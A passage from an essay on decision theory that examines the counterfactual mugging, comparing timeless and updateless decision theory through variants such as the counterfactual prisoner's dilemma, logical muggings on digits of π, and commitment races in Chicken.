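where w measures how much a dollar on heads matters to her compared with a dollar on tails. Paying is then worth −100 + 10,000w, which is positive if w is above 1 per cent. Hearing "tails" tells her which branch she is in, but it doesn't change w. She also needs to think that her choice makes a difference to the heads branch. TDT's logical node provides this link, and so does the evidence that her act gives an evidential agent. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, the approach doesn't work for orthodox causal agents.

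Paying is easiest to justify if the coin is quantum. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in its own branch of reality, so someone very like you sees heads, and you may care about her as you would about a sister. Nesov's postscript rules out this argument by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches.

The remaining case for paying rests on concern for a branch that exists nowhere. A forum participant defended this concern with a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if you would have handed over the money had it landed the other way. An agent who ignores the other branch, and who treats her answers to the two results as separate choices, refuses either way and always gets nothing. An agent who cares about both branches always comes out $9,900 ahead. The participant couldn't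 think of a game in which ignoring the other branch was certain to do better.

This is a good argument for being someone who cares. But the caring agent in the symmetrical game collects her money in the branch she is actually in, while the person who pays after tails in Nesov's game gets nothing. Kavka's point about the toxin also applies here, that you don't come to have a concern just because it would be useful to have it.

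A larger difficulty is that an agent with the new utility function never had TDT's dynamic inconsistency, because she prefers paying both before and after the toss. Her example therefore doesn't show what someone who cares only about their own money should do. One forum participant complained that it isn't interesting to make a follower of one decision theory imitate another by changing what she wants. *Disentangling four motivations* even treats preferences about counterfactual worlds as one description of what it means to be updateless. An agent who weights each branch by its prior probability still updates her beliefs, but the update doesn't affect her answer to Omega, and she pays just as a UDT agent does.

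### Repeated muggings

Yudkowsky's argument for paying an Omega who keeps coming back relies on later coins that the agent has not yet seen. The older LessWrong wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, says that causal decision theory seems to give the same advice. It does if Omega judges people partly by their record, because paying then builds a reputation, as it does for a shopkeeper who honours a refund he could have avoided. If there is one further round, each percentage point added to the chance that Omega expects her to pay in it is worth $50 to a causal agent, so she will hand over $100 today if this raises that chance by more than 2 points.

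Even someone who thinks it irrational to pay in Nesov's game can therefore pay in this one. Her later self gets the benefit in the only branch she believes in, and she still gives no weight to the possibility that today's coin landed heads.

If Omega returned every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, an agent who updates would refuse every time, because no future toss could repay her. With a new toss each round, she would still refuse in a round she knew was the last, because she would have nothing further to gain. If she treats each round as a separate decision and Omega predicts perfectly, she also knows in the second-to-last round that paying won't win her anything in the last one, so she refuses there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Repetition gives her a reason to pay only if she can't be sure which round is the last, or if she thinks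 one computation determines her answer in all of them.

### Redrawing the graph

We could also keep TDT's rule unchanged and give it a different graph. The standard graph of the mugging has one node for money. We could replace it with two, one for money on tails, which depends on her answer, and one for money on heads, which depends on Omega's prediction. If her utility is the average of the two, setting D to "pay" gives −50 + 5,000, or $4,950, even after she has heard "tails".

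A stranger change with the same effect is to draw an arrow from D to the coin and specify that the coin is fair whatever D returns. The arrow represents no influence, but it puts the coin downstream of D, and TDT recomputes everything downstream of D. This is how the hitchhiker in the city came to imagine herself back in the desert. If recomputing the coin means starting again from its original probabilities, the agent in the mugging no longer takes the report of tails into account, so she pays.

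Nesov raised the general objection in a forum discussion. He said that a suitable graph can make a TDT agent agree with anything UDT recommends, and that in the mugging this means modelling Omega's dependence on the agent's decision in more detail. But TDT doesn't reach that answer naturally, because somebody has to add the extra dependence from outside. Changing the graph can also make TDT disagree with UDT. If we delete the arrow from D to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent takes both boxes.

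A reply in the same discussion suggested that a natural enough translation between the two theories would at least show how much each could express. Another participant asked for a natural graph on which TDT pays, and nobody produced one. The graph with two money nodes is natural only for an agent who already cares about the heads branch. A graph with a simulated listener on heads is accurate only if Omega or somebody like Bill runs the simulation. The only justification for the arrow from D to the coin is that it makes her pay.

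## Is the change of mind a fault?

On the plain graph, a TDT agent wants before the toss to be an agent that pays, but it refuses to pay after the coin lands tails. People often change their minds without being irrational, so calling this reversal a defect requires a standard for when a change of mind is a fault. Yudkowsky proposed one and used it against both older theories before he introduced his own.

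### The same-outcome test

Paying to bind yourself in advance isn't always a sign of inconsistency. Yudkowsky takes an example from McClennen, in which Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column then cooperates or exploits. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

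Column gains by exploiting, whatever Row does, so Row plays safe and each gets 2. Column would give up 0.2 to bind himself to cooperate, because Row would then trust him and he would end up with 2.8. But his preferences never reverse. He would give up the 0.2 because he has to convince Row. If he only resolved privately to cooperate, Row might still play safe and leave him with 1.

Yudkowsky therefore counts a willingness to pay for commitment as a fault only if people who commit early to an act end up with the same outcome, apart from the cost of committing, as people who decide on that act at the last moment. In that case, an agent who pays to commit can only be buying protection from her own later self.

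Newcomb's problem meets the condition because Omega predicts hesitant people as well as resolute ones. People who take only box B find the million whether they decided last week or just now. Yet a causal agent would pay to resolve in advance to take only box B, and without that resolution she takes both boxes. She can object that an early resolution causes Omega to fill the box, while a late decision does not. Yudkowsky replies that the point of deciding is the outcome, so a difference in causal relations shouldn't matter when the outcomes are identical.

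He applies the same standard to evidential agents in a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. In a blind trial, you drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal probability. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other gives you one for vanilla. You then choose an ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000 after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. Of the earlier subjects who chose each flavour, 90 per cent had drunk the matching soda.

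An evidential agent values her options as follows:

| | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Committing before she drinks | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Choosing in front of the ice cream | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Before the evidential agent drinks, committing to a flavor tells her nothing about which soda she will get, so she prefers vanilla for the extra $1,000. After she drinks, choosing chocolate is good news about which soda she got, so she switches. Yet for a given soda, eating vanilla brings the same payment whether she decided on it before or after drinking. She can protest that only her later choice is evidence about the soda. Yudkowsky argues that if we dismiss this protest, we must in fairness dismiss the causal agent's protest too.

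Yudkowsky also tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and settled on vanilla, though one of them said chocolate first. The fourth took both boxes and chose vanilla. Yudkowsky says this is a small sample, but the three one-boxers gave the answers that people would want to commit to in advance. Of CDT, EDT and TDT, only TDT gives that pair of answers, because setting D changes Omega's prediction but not which soda the agent drank.

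### The mugging passes the test

Suppose one person decides before Omega's toss to pay on tails, and another doesn't consider the question until Omega asks for the money. If both pay, each loses $100 on tails and would have received $10,000 on heads. If both refuse, each gets nothing. The timing of the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but a TDT agent would give almost $4,950 before the toss for a binding commitment to pay, and without one would refuse to pay the $100 on tails. TDT is therefore dynamically inconsistent by the test Yudkowsky used against rival theories.

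She can protest, as the others did, that her two decisions differ in more than their outcomes, because she knows different things when she makes them. Yudkowsky's wording gives her some support. When he restates his test, he applies it to agents who want different commitments at different times "without having learned new information", but a TDT agent has learned that the coin fell tails.

Taken literally, though, the proviso would excuse too much. In Yudkowsky's game with the hundred-sided die, the person who pays a penny to move the switch back has also learned something, that the die came up 34 or lower. Yet he presents her as a standard case of inconsistency. To be consistent with that verdict, the proviso must cover only information that the earlier plan didn't allow for. The plan to pay Omega was made for the case where the coin lands tails, so on that reading, learning that it did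 doesn't excuse the change of mind.

The test therefore counts against TDT, but it doesn't show which of the agent's two preferences is mistaken. She could become consistent by paying after tails, or by not caring beforehand whether she is a payer. The second option is hard to take seriously, since it means turning down a gamble worth $4,950, but the clash between the two preferences isn't enough to rule it out.

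### Wishing for a different procedure

Yudkowsky also argues from reflective consistency, which means not wishing for a different decision procedure. Suppose an agent would decide at seven in the morning to do one thing at nine, but at eight would decide to do another. If she considered the whole problem at six, she would want a procedure that makes whichever decision leads to the better outcome, both at seven and at eight. In the mugging, with the coin tossed at half past seven, she wishes at six for a procedure that will still choose at eight to pay.

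An agent can be reflectively consistent by valuing her way of thinking so highly that no sum would persuade her to change it. She would then never wish to be different. Isaac Asimov, for example, once said that in Newcomb's problem he would take only box A, the one with the $1,000. Yudkowsky calls this kind of consistency trivial. It isn't available to an agent who cares only about money.

The causal theorist James Joyce gives a better reply, which Yudkowsky quotes. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000 in a Newcomb problem, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits she wishes she were like Irene, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, and that taking the money was right given her own. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel wishes only to be someone who takes one box, and that nothing except her own choice prevents this. She isn't wishing for Irene's genes, upbringing,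 or even way of reasoning.

The refuser in the mugging needs Joyce's reply less than Rachel does, because Rachel still envies Irene afterwards. Before the toss, the refuser wishes she were a payer, and she wishes it again if the coin lands heads. But if it lands tails and she is asked for money, she is glad to be $100 better off than the payers and has nobody to envy. This makes TDT's reflective inconsistency easier to accept than CDT's, although it is still reflective inconsistency by Yudkowsky's definition.

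### When is a problem fair?

Even Yudkowsky doesn't think an agent's decision procedure is faulty whenever she wishes she had a different one. His counterexample is the Alphabetical Box, in which a superintelligence shows you box A, containing $1,000, and box B, containing $2,000. It will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you choose a box because its label comes first in the alphabet. Calculating that taking box A will save her doesn't satisfy the superintelligence, because it reads your thoughts and objects to that reasoning. An agent who could edit her own code would make herself alphabetise on this one occasion, but it would be odd to conclude that alphabetising is the rational way to make decisions.

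The superintelligence here favours a particular way of choosing. Yudkowsky excludes such cases by restricting his standard to decision-determined problems, in which the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what she chooses. His version of Newcomb's problem qualifies because anyone who takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. Nozick's original doesn't, because its predictor penalises people who decide by tossing a coin.

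Causal agents do best on a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on what anyone expects her to do. For the wider class, decision-determined problems, he imagines an agent named Gloria, who knows what each choice leads to and always makes the best one. She has no use for commitments and never wishes to be anybody else. TDT is supposed to choose as Gloria does whenever the problem is decision-determined and the agent fully understands it.

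Yudkowsky's definition excludes the mugging from this class. The mechanism may refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point, but on heads, Omega's payment depends on how she would answer a request it never makes. Yudkowsky includes this restriction so that a predictor uses no more information about the agent than her actual choices will reveal. If the mugging were in the class, Gloria would compare $4,950 with $0 and pay, and TDT would fail at the job he gave it.

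But Yudkowsky doesn't keep to the restriction. A hitchhiker who wouldn't pay never gets to the city, so she never faces the decision that the driver's judgement depends on. Yudkowsky still treats the hitchhiker problem as one for Gloria, as long as the driver predicts perfectly. He also says that an agent following any reflectively consistent theory must leave the $1,000 when the boxes are transparent and she can see the million, although an accurate predictor will hardly ever put the million there for someone who would take both boxes.

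One could loosen the definition to admit any decision that the agent is sure to face if she is disposed to make it well. This would include the hitchhiker problem, since someone who would pay the driver always reaches the city, but exclude the mugging, since someone who would pay Omega has only an even chance of being asked. The change needs some justification beyond that result, however, because Omega isn't prejudiced as the superintelligence with the boxes is. A person who pays on tails only because "pay" comes before "refuse" in the alphabet would get her $10,000 on heads like any other payer.

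There is still a case for leaving out decisions that nobody faces. Suppose an eccentric gives $1,000,000 to everyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but never sets out any boxes. One-boxers miss the prize, but this hardly shows that they choose badly, since another eccentric might reward the opposite disposition. An agent who took such prizes into account would need to know how likely she was to have met each eccentric. The No-mega case raised the same difficulty for paying Omega.

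Causal theorists made a similar complaint to Yudkowsky, that it is unfair to reward people for anything but their acts. He replied that people are constantly rewarded for other things in ordinary life. Parfit's driver needn't have any views about rationality. He may be a selfish man who will spend $20 on food and petrol if he expects $100 in return, and he can form that expectation because people's faces and voices reveal their intentions. Yudkowsky argues that if other people's treatment of us depends even slightly on what they expect us to do (he suggests a figure of 0.0001), a causal agent's estimates will be slightly wrong.

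Situations like the counterfactual mugging also arise in everyday life. Suppose two neighbours know that a storm will damage one of their houses, with equal chances for each. Helping with the repairs costs $1,000 worth of work and saves the owner $5,000. Each will help only if she thinks the other would have done the same. Before the storm, it is worth being a helpful neighbour if this raises your chance of getting help by more than 20 percentage points. Once the storm has hit the house next door, you are in the same position as someone who has heard "tails". Real neighbours also care about their reputations and the next storm, which gives even a causal agent reasons to help. But when those reasons are too weak to matter, a TDT agent who knows that her own house is undamaged does not help. Her neighbour may have predicted this, and would then not have helped her either.

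Yudkowsky expected people to find problems his theory couldn't solve. He suggested they ask which class of problems the old theory solves, whether a wider class also includes the new problem, and what procedure solves the wider class. For the mugging, the natural wider class contains problems whose outcomes can depend on an agent's whole policy, including how she would answer requests that nobody makes. An updateless agent does best on average in this class. So anyone who accepts the wider class as fair would move from TDT to something like UDT by asking the same questions that led Yudkowsky from CDT to TDT.

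### Can someone exploit her?

A more practical test is whether the agent can be exploited, because an agent who can be talked into a sure loss seems to be making a mistake whatever we think of her principles. Suppose a TDT agent realises that she will refuse to pay Omega unless she binds herself. A dealer sells her a contract like Nesov's for $10, under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses. She is naive only in not foreseeing that she will want to get out of it.

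If the coin lands tails, the dealer offers to tear up the contract for $50. Under the contract, her best option is to pay Omega $100. Without it she can refuse, so the release saves her $50 and she buys it. Omega foresaw this, so it would have given her nothing on heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, with release after tails | −$10 | −$60 |
| No contract | $0 | $0 |
| Contract with no way out | $9,990 | −$110 |

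She loses money however the coin lands, and the dealer doesn't need to know anything she doesn't. It is the same trick as taking two pennies from the person with the switch. It depends on Omega's foresight, because she would end up with $9,990 on heads if Omega noticed the contract but failed to predict the release.

An agent who understands herself foresees that she would later buy the release, so she doesn't buy the contract. The dealer makes no money from her, but unless she can commit herself more firmly, she also gives up the $4,950 that a payer expects. She would pay nearly that much for a contract the dealer couldn't cancel. Yudkowsky suggests that a one-boxer might unsettle a causal agent with the principle that a prudent person shouldn't pay to have fewer options. A TDT agent's willingness to buy the binding contract breaks the same principle. She can answer that the option to refuse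 only ever benefits the person who uses it, but a two-boxer could say the same about the option to take the second box.

So the certain loss catches only an agent who misjudges her own future behaviour. One who foresees it merely forgoes an average, and the refuser has never accepted that this average should guide her after tails. A forum participant found a way to turn the average into a certainty. Before the toss, a payer bets $5,050 on tails at even odds:

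heads: 10,000 − 5,050 = 4,950

tails: 5,050 − 100 = 4,950

A refuser cannot guarantee herself a gain by betting on the coin at even odds, because she would lose as much on one side as she would win on the other. Whatever she bets, a payer can choose a bet that leaves him exactly $4,950 ahead of her however the coin lands, so the difference between them is not due to luck.

Another participant objected at once that the bet requires notice before the toss, and in Nesov's story there is none. With notice, the agent could simply have committed herself to paying. The bet also wouldn't help a TDT agent who had notice but couldn't commit. On tails she would collect her $5,050 and still refuse Omega, so on heads Omega would pay her nothing and she would lose the bet. The argument is a good measure of how much her later refusal costs her, but it gives someone who first hears of the game after tails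 no new reason to pay.

An updateless agent isn't safe from exploitation in every situation either. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents who become aware of possibilities they had never conceived of, and who may then have to extend their priors to cover them. It defines one property for choosing what is best in advance and another for being unexploitable, and shows that in such problems an agent can't in general have both. A person who had never imagined anything like Omega is in that kind of situation, so following the best advance policy may not protect her from exploitation.

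### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Someone who refuses to pay after tails can point out that she is $100 richer than those who paid in the same position. Chris Leong's counterfactual prisoner's dilemma removes this defence. This is the symmetrical mugging from the previous section, which Leong and another forum participant thought of independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and whether you receive the $10,000 depends on what you would have done had it landed the other way.

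| Your policy | Winnings on heads | Winnings on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here, the second prisoner is the version of you who saw the coin land the other way. Whatever that version would have done, refusing now saves you $100. But if you refuse after either result, you end up in the bottom row, with less money than the payer however the coin lands. In *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, Leong takes this to suggest that it is a mistake to consider only the branch you are in.

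A TDT agent's outcome depends on how many logical nodes her graph contains. If one computation produces both answers, setting it to "pay" after tails costs her $100 but also changes Omega's prediction about heads, which brings in $10,000, so she pays. If the two answers have separate nodes, setting her answer to tails does not change her answer to heads. She refuses, and she would have refused on heads too, so she is certain to get nothing.

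The main objection is based on the possibility of a single node. A commenter under Leong's post pointed out that an evidential agent can also collect $9,900 if she thinks her answers to the two results are closely enough correlated. She pays for the sake of her winnings in the branch she is in. A participant in another discussion compared heads and tails to the colour of the walls in two rooms where identical people are making the same choice. The colour doesn't affect what they decide. Someone can therefore pay in Leong's game without caring about the branch that didn't happen, and refuse in Nesov's, where paying after tails brings her no money.

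One suggested repair is to make the game lopsided, so that Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. An agent who pays on heads might then refuse on tails, so we could no longer assume that her two answers are linked. But paying on both sides would still leave her with $9,900 or $9,800, and when the prize is $10,000, it is hard to see why an extra $100 should change anyone's reasoning. The answers are therefore probably still linked, though they might not be if the two amounts were much further apart.

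If the answers really are separate, an agent who updates still does badly even if she chooses a whole policy. Once she has heard "tails", the best row of the original table is "pay on heads only", which would give her $10,000, so she refuses to pay. If she had heard "heads", she would have chosen "pay on tails only" for the same reason and refused then too. Omega predicts both refusals, so she gets nothing either way. An agent who chooses her policy by her prior probabilities picks "pay on both" and sticks to it. For someone whose answers aren't linked, this is a stronger argument against updating than the mugging itself, because the agent who refuses is worse off by her own standards in the branch she knows to be real.

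Leong later gave a starker version of the game in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result, explains the game and asks for $1. After you answer, it opens the envelope and, if it predicted that you would have refused, does $1,000,000 worth of damage to you. Someone who always pays therefore loses $1 however the coin lands, while someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000.

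A commenter replied that he would refuse, because his refusal could hurt only a hypothetical self who didn't exist. Others answered that the envelope does exist and contains a prediction about someone who has just announced that he would refuse in either case, so he is the one harmed. This seems right, and it shows how easily someone who thinks "the other branch isn't real" can mistakenly conclude that nothing in this branch depends on what he would have done in the other.

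The new version has its own weakness. Omega now makes a threat instead of offering a prize, and some people who would pay to earn a prize refuse on principle to give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, that Omega can't be deterred and that it will never do this again. Another commenter asked what causal theorists should learn from the game, since they already know that they lose when Omega designs the problem. They can say, as Gibbard and Harper did, that such a problem rewards irrational people.

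A TDT agent can't say that without giving up her own case against CDT. But she doesn't need to if her answers are linked, because she then pays in both of Leong's games. These are what Demski calls all-upside problems, where the person who pays also gets the benefit. He says in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled these problems but not mixed-upside ones. A refuser could hold a theory like that, pay whenever paying makes her better off in the branch she is in, and still keep her $100 when Nesov's Omega asks for it.

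## How far back should the agent's viewpoint go?

An agent who pays Nesov's Omega after the coin lands tails relies on a probability of heads that she no longer holds. But she has held many earlier beliefs, and if she goes back to one, she has to decide which.

### Where the one half comes from

In Nesov's story, Omega supplies the probability by saying that the coin was fair. MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) takes away that help. An urn holds one marble, either red or blue, and Omega looks inside. On blue, it asks you for 1,000 units of utility. On red, it gives you 1,000 units if it predicts that you would have paid on blue. If r is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth

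1,000r − 1,000(1 − r) = 2,000r − 1,000

which is positive only when r is above one half. You have spent years investigating the marble, and your value of r has gone up and down. When it stood at 60 per cent, a payer could expect to gain 200 units, and when it stood at 40 per cent, to lose 200. Without your knowledge, other people have also been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega shows you a graph of the prices. It then reports that the marble is blue and asks you to pay.

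One commenter gave the usual advice to do the best you can with all the information you have. That information includes Omega's report, which puts r at zero, so you would refuse to pay. Someone who wants to pay has to ignore the report and then say what else she is ignoring. Another commenter explained that she must estimate how likely red was given that the game took place, not given that Omega is now asking her for money. He called this an utterly alien question about probability because it imposes a viewpoint that isn't hers. But he found a parallel in courts, which have to guard against hindsight when they judge how likely something looked beforehand.

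The coin raises the same difficulty. Nesov says in a postscript that it lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so somebody who had measured the toss precisely enough could have predicted the result. If an observer had been 99.9 per cent sure of tails as the coin left Omega's hand, she would have valued being a payer at 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100, or −$89.90. The probability of one half reflects how little the agent knew, and a better-informed earlier self would have used another number. This is easy to miss with Nesov's stakes, because the prize is 100 times the price and only someone nearly certain of tails would reach a different verdict. It is easier to see in MBlume's version, where the stakes are equal.

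If the agent uses the beliefs she held just before Omega spoke, her answer depends on when she happened to see the marble. Had she peeked into the urn a minute earlier and seen that it was blue, she would refuse. Timing made the same difference for the two agents who rewrote themselves on Monday and Wednesday. She can avoid this problem entirely by using the beliefs she had before she learned anything, but at that point she had no good grounds for most of the probabilities she now needs.

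### A prior over predictors

Her earliest self would have to estimate which predictors she is likely to meet. With No-mega's prize at $10,000, paying Omega is the better policy only if she gives Omega a prior probability above about 0.67. So if she had heard equally little about both predictors and gave each a probability of 0.5, she should refuse to pay.

She can't get around this by treating the two meetings separately. No-mega asks her for nothing and looks only at what she would do if Omega asked, so a single answer determines both payments. Refusing can be the better policy even if No-mega is unlikely. If it gave $1,000,000 instead of $10,000, a prior probability of 0.5% would be enough.

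An agent who reasons from her earliest viewpoint can't dismiss No-mega as absurd. We have some reason to, because we have learned that ordinary life contains many people like Parfit's driver, who help those they expect to repay them, and hardly anyone who rewards people for being the sort who wouldn't. But from her earliest viewpoint, she hasn't learned this yet and can't use it. She also can't start with a prior that leaves out strange possibilities, because she needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she is in. A broad prior will contain many No-megas, including whole worlds whose inhabitants reward people for updating.

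The claim that an updateless agent pays Omega therefore relies on an assumption about her prior. Analyses of the puzzle give her a prior in which the coin is fair and Omega's game is the only thing at stake, so paying has an expected value of $4,950. Nobody has shown that paying is also worthwhile under a prior broad enough for her to have started from it and learned about coins and predictors.

### When the coin is a digit of π

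The difficulty gets worse if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip. In the logical version of the mugging, Omega picks a digit of π that you haven't calculated, say the 10,000th after the decimal point. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. Until you do the calculation, you have no reason to favour either answer, so being disposed to pay again seems to be worth $4,950 on average.

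The digit is 8. Once you have worked this out, you can prove that an odd digit is impossible, because it would contradict arithmetic. To pay, you have to give weight to that impossible case.

Dai's updateless algorithm can still fail in this case. It doesn't use its input to infer which world it is in, but it has to do mathematics to work out what would follow from each answer. If Omega tells it that the digit is even, it goes on treating both answers as possible and pays, but if it calculates the digit itself, it rules out the odd case and refuses. Supposing that Omega can foresee this refusal, the algorithm loses a gamble worth $4,950. It would therefore do better not to calculate the digit, even though an updateless agent was supposed to have no reason to avoid information.

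*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the conflict using two agents. A "stupid" agent can't compute the digit and should agree to pay. A "smart" agent finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and should refuse. But suppose the stupid agent has to write the program for a smart one and will receive its winnings. Its only decision is whether the program pays, and paying amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The stupid agent takes the bet, so it writes a smart agent that pays. A smart agent that refuses is not the one its maker would have wanted, which is the same as the objection to TDT in the coin case.

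*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that if an agent must keep using the probabilities it had before it could calculate, it needs a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements. It has to follow that prior forever, even when a statement has become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The post asks whether we should go on caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 and accept bargains that help our copies there.

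One reply in the discussion is that we should not pay. The argument is that an updateless agent learns from an ordinary observation where it is among the possible worlds, and can respond without changing its view of which worlds there are. A mathematical discovery changes the collection of worlds itself, so the agent's old evaluation of its policies was mistaken. An agent could therefore be updateless about coin flips but still update on proofs.

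That line is attractive but may not hold. Another commenter imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the mathematics. The deterministic coin also blurs the line, since one could calculate its result with enough data about the toss.

How Omega chose the digit matters too. If it searched π for an even digit and then asked for money, assigning a probability of one half would be a mistake and paying would be foolish. One participant said he would treat the digit as random if he could verify that Omega had picked its position for an unrelated reason, such as our having ten fingers. Another suggested that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to ask for money on odd digits or on even ones. This makes the game fair but turns it back into Nesov's original, because the agent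 can be updateless about the coin and is free to calculate the digit.

The logical mugging is particularly awkward for TDT and its successors because they are built on uncertainty about mathematics. A TDT agent compares what would follow if her own computation returned "pay" with what would follow if it returned "refuse". A fixed program with a fixed input has only one output, so one of those suppositions is as impossible as 8 being odd. A causal agent who doesn't reason this way can dismiss the possibility that the digit is odd, but a TDT agent needs to explain why she considers one impossibility and ignores the other. Her best answer is that she has already worked out the digit but not yet her own decision. But this means that she can consider fewer possibilities as she gets better at mathematics.

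The 2013 workshop sought an algorithm that would keep the benefits of both calculation and ignorance. A good agent should pay in the logical mugging, but if someone offers it a straight bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit first and win. The proposed algorithm gives weight to two theories, one in which the digit is even and one in which it is odd, although one of them must be inconsistent. It then chooses which program to run next rather than choosing an answer directly. For the straight bet, "calculate the digit and bet on the result" wins under both theories, while "bet on even" wins under only one. For the mugging, "pay" does best on average. So the agent calculates only when a calculation would help under either theory. The write-up presents this as a success, though the algorithm was cautiously numbered version 1.5 in case it turned out to be wrong. The algorithm also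 needs a suitable logical prior, inherited from whoever built the agent, which again raises the question of whose ignorance to use.

### Races to commit

An agent who fixes her policy early can also get into trouble with other agents who are doing the same. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can drive straight on or swerve. If one visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, applies this to agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat that someone else makes first. Such agents gain by committing as early as possible.

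How "early" a commitment is depends on how little the agent has learned about her opponent when she makes it, not on clock time. If she first works out that her opponent is sure to dare, her best reply is to swerve, and an opponent who can predict this will dare. She would have done better to commit before thinking about him. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making a great many commitments at once.

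The payoffs in *Open-minded updatelessness* show how this goes wrong. A driver loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves when the other dares, and nothing if she dares when the other swerves. Suppose she thinks there is a probability c that the other driver has already committed to daring, and that he will otherwise swerve once he sees her commitment. If she commits now, she expects to lose 10c. If she waits, we can suppose that he commits first and she swerves, losing 1. She therefore commits whenever c is below 0.1. If the other driver reasons the same way from an equally low estimate, they both dare and each loses 10. Each did what was best by their own prior, but both priors were wrong about whether the other driver would commit to daring.

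In Kokotajlo's own example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. They have adopted slightly different definitions of a fair split, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war. Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early acts on agents before they are intelligent enough to foresee this and choose better commitments. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but he says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea and is now glad he had no way to commit himself.

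The race is a problem for the case for paying because the driver who dares follows the same reasoning as the payer. The payer does well against Omega because she doesn't let the news of tails change her answer, and the driver likewise refuses to let news of her opponent change what she does. Both agents give up the benefit of responding to what they learn in exchange for being predictable. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs were when she fixed her policy, and in Omega's game they were accurate by stipulation.

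The agent can't avoid the exchange by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision will depend on everything she has learned, and a predictor can take advantage of that. If the decision doesn't depend on what she has learned, she was updateless all along. She could make a narrow exception if she knew exactly which situations were coming, though she rarely does. For instance, she could resolve to work out a digit of π only if a quiz-show host asked for it, and to forget it afterwards.

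Defenders of updatelessness deny that their agent has to fear learning. On their view, learning just means reacting to news as her past self would have wanted, so she can take in any fact and still coordinate with her other possible selves. This describes the ideal agent fairly, but it answers the objection only for situations that her past self could foresee and had sensible opinions about. If her past self had barely thought about Chicken, she might have wanted the agent to dare.

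### Updating on some things and not on others

Partly updateless agents fall between those who update on everything and those who never update. They revise the probabilities they use for decisions in response to some kinds of information but not others. The simplest kind updates these probabilities on each fact after a fixed delay. Suppose the agent sees the coin land tails, and Omega then asks her for $100 every week because of that toss. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that she would pay. A fully updateless agent pays every week forever, because each request looks as good by her prior as the last. After ten years she has paid $52,000. An agent with a one-year delay pays $5,200 and then stops.

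The second agent seems more sensible, but she has the same dynamic inconsistency as TDT, delayed by a year. Before the toss, she would pay for a way to commit herself to keep paying after the first year, but when that year is over, she stops. Her defence is that a prior is only as good as the thinking that went into it. If you were unsure which of two priors to use and later found out, you would not want to keep giving the mistaken one half the weight. It is hard to distinguish this kind of discovery from merely learning how a coin fell.

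*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) distinguishes learning evidence from becoming aware of new possibilities. When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, she finds out which of two known possibilities is true, and she doesn't update on that. When she first hears of Omega, she becomes aware of a possibility she had never considered. A closed-minded agent ignores new possibilities and sticks to her plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have started with had she been aware of them, then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those still available to her.

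The paper's example is again Chicken. Alice faces a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy perfectly. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does. Alice has never imagined a crazy predictor, who dares regardless. Then she sees the predictor dare, and the possibility occurs to her. Suppose she decides that she should have given it a probability of one half:

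| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The closed-minded Alice drives on and crashes if he is crazy, while the open-minded Alice swerves, as she would for any prior probability of craziness above one in ten. But a normal predictor can foresee this too, so he dares on purpose to make her consider that he might be crazy. She then swerves and loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. In a more guarded version of the theory, she ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would expose her to this trick, but then she crashes into the drivers who really are crazy. The paper favors the version that sometimes gets exploited.

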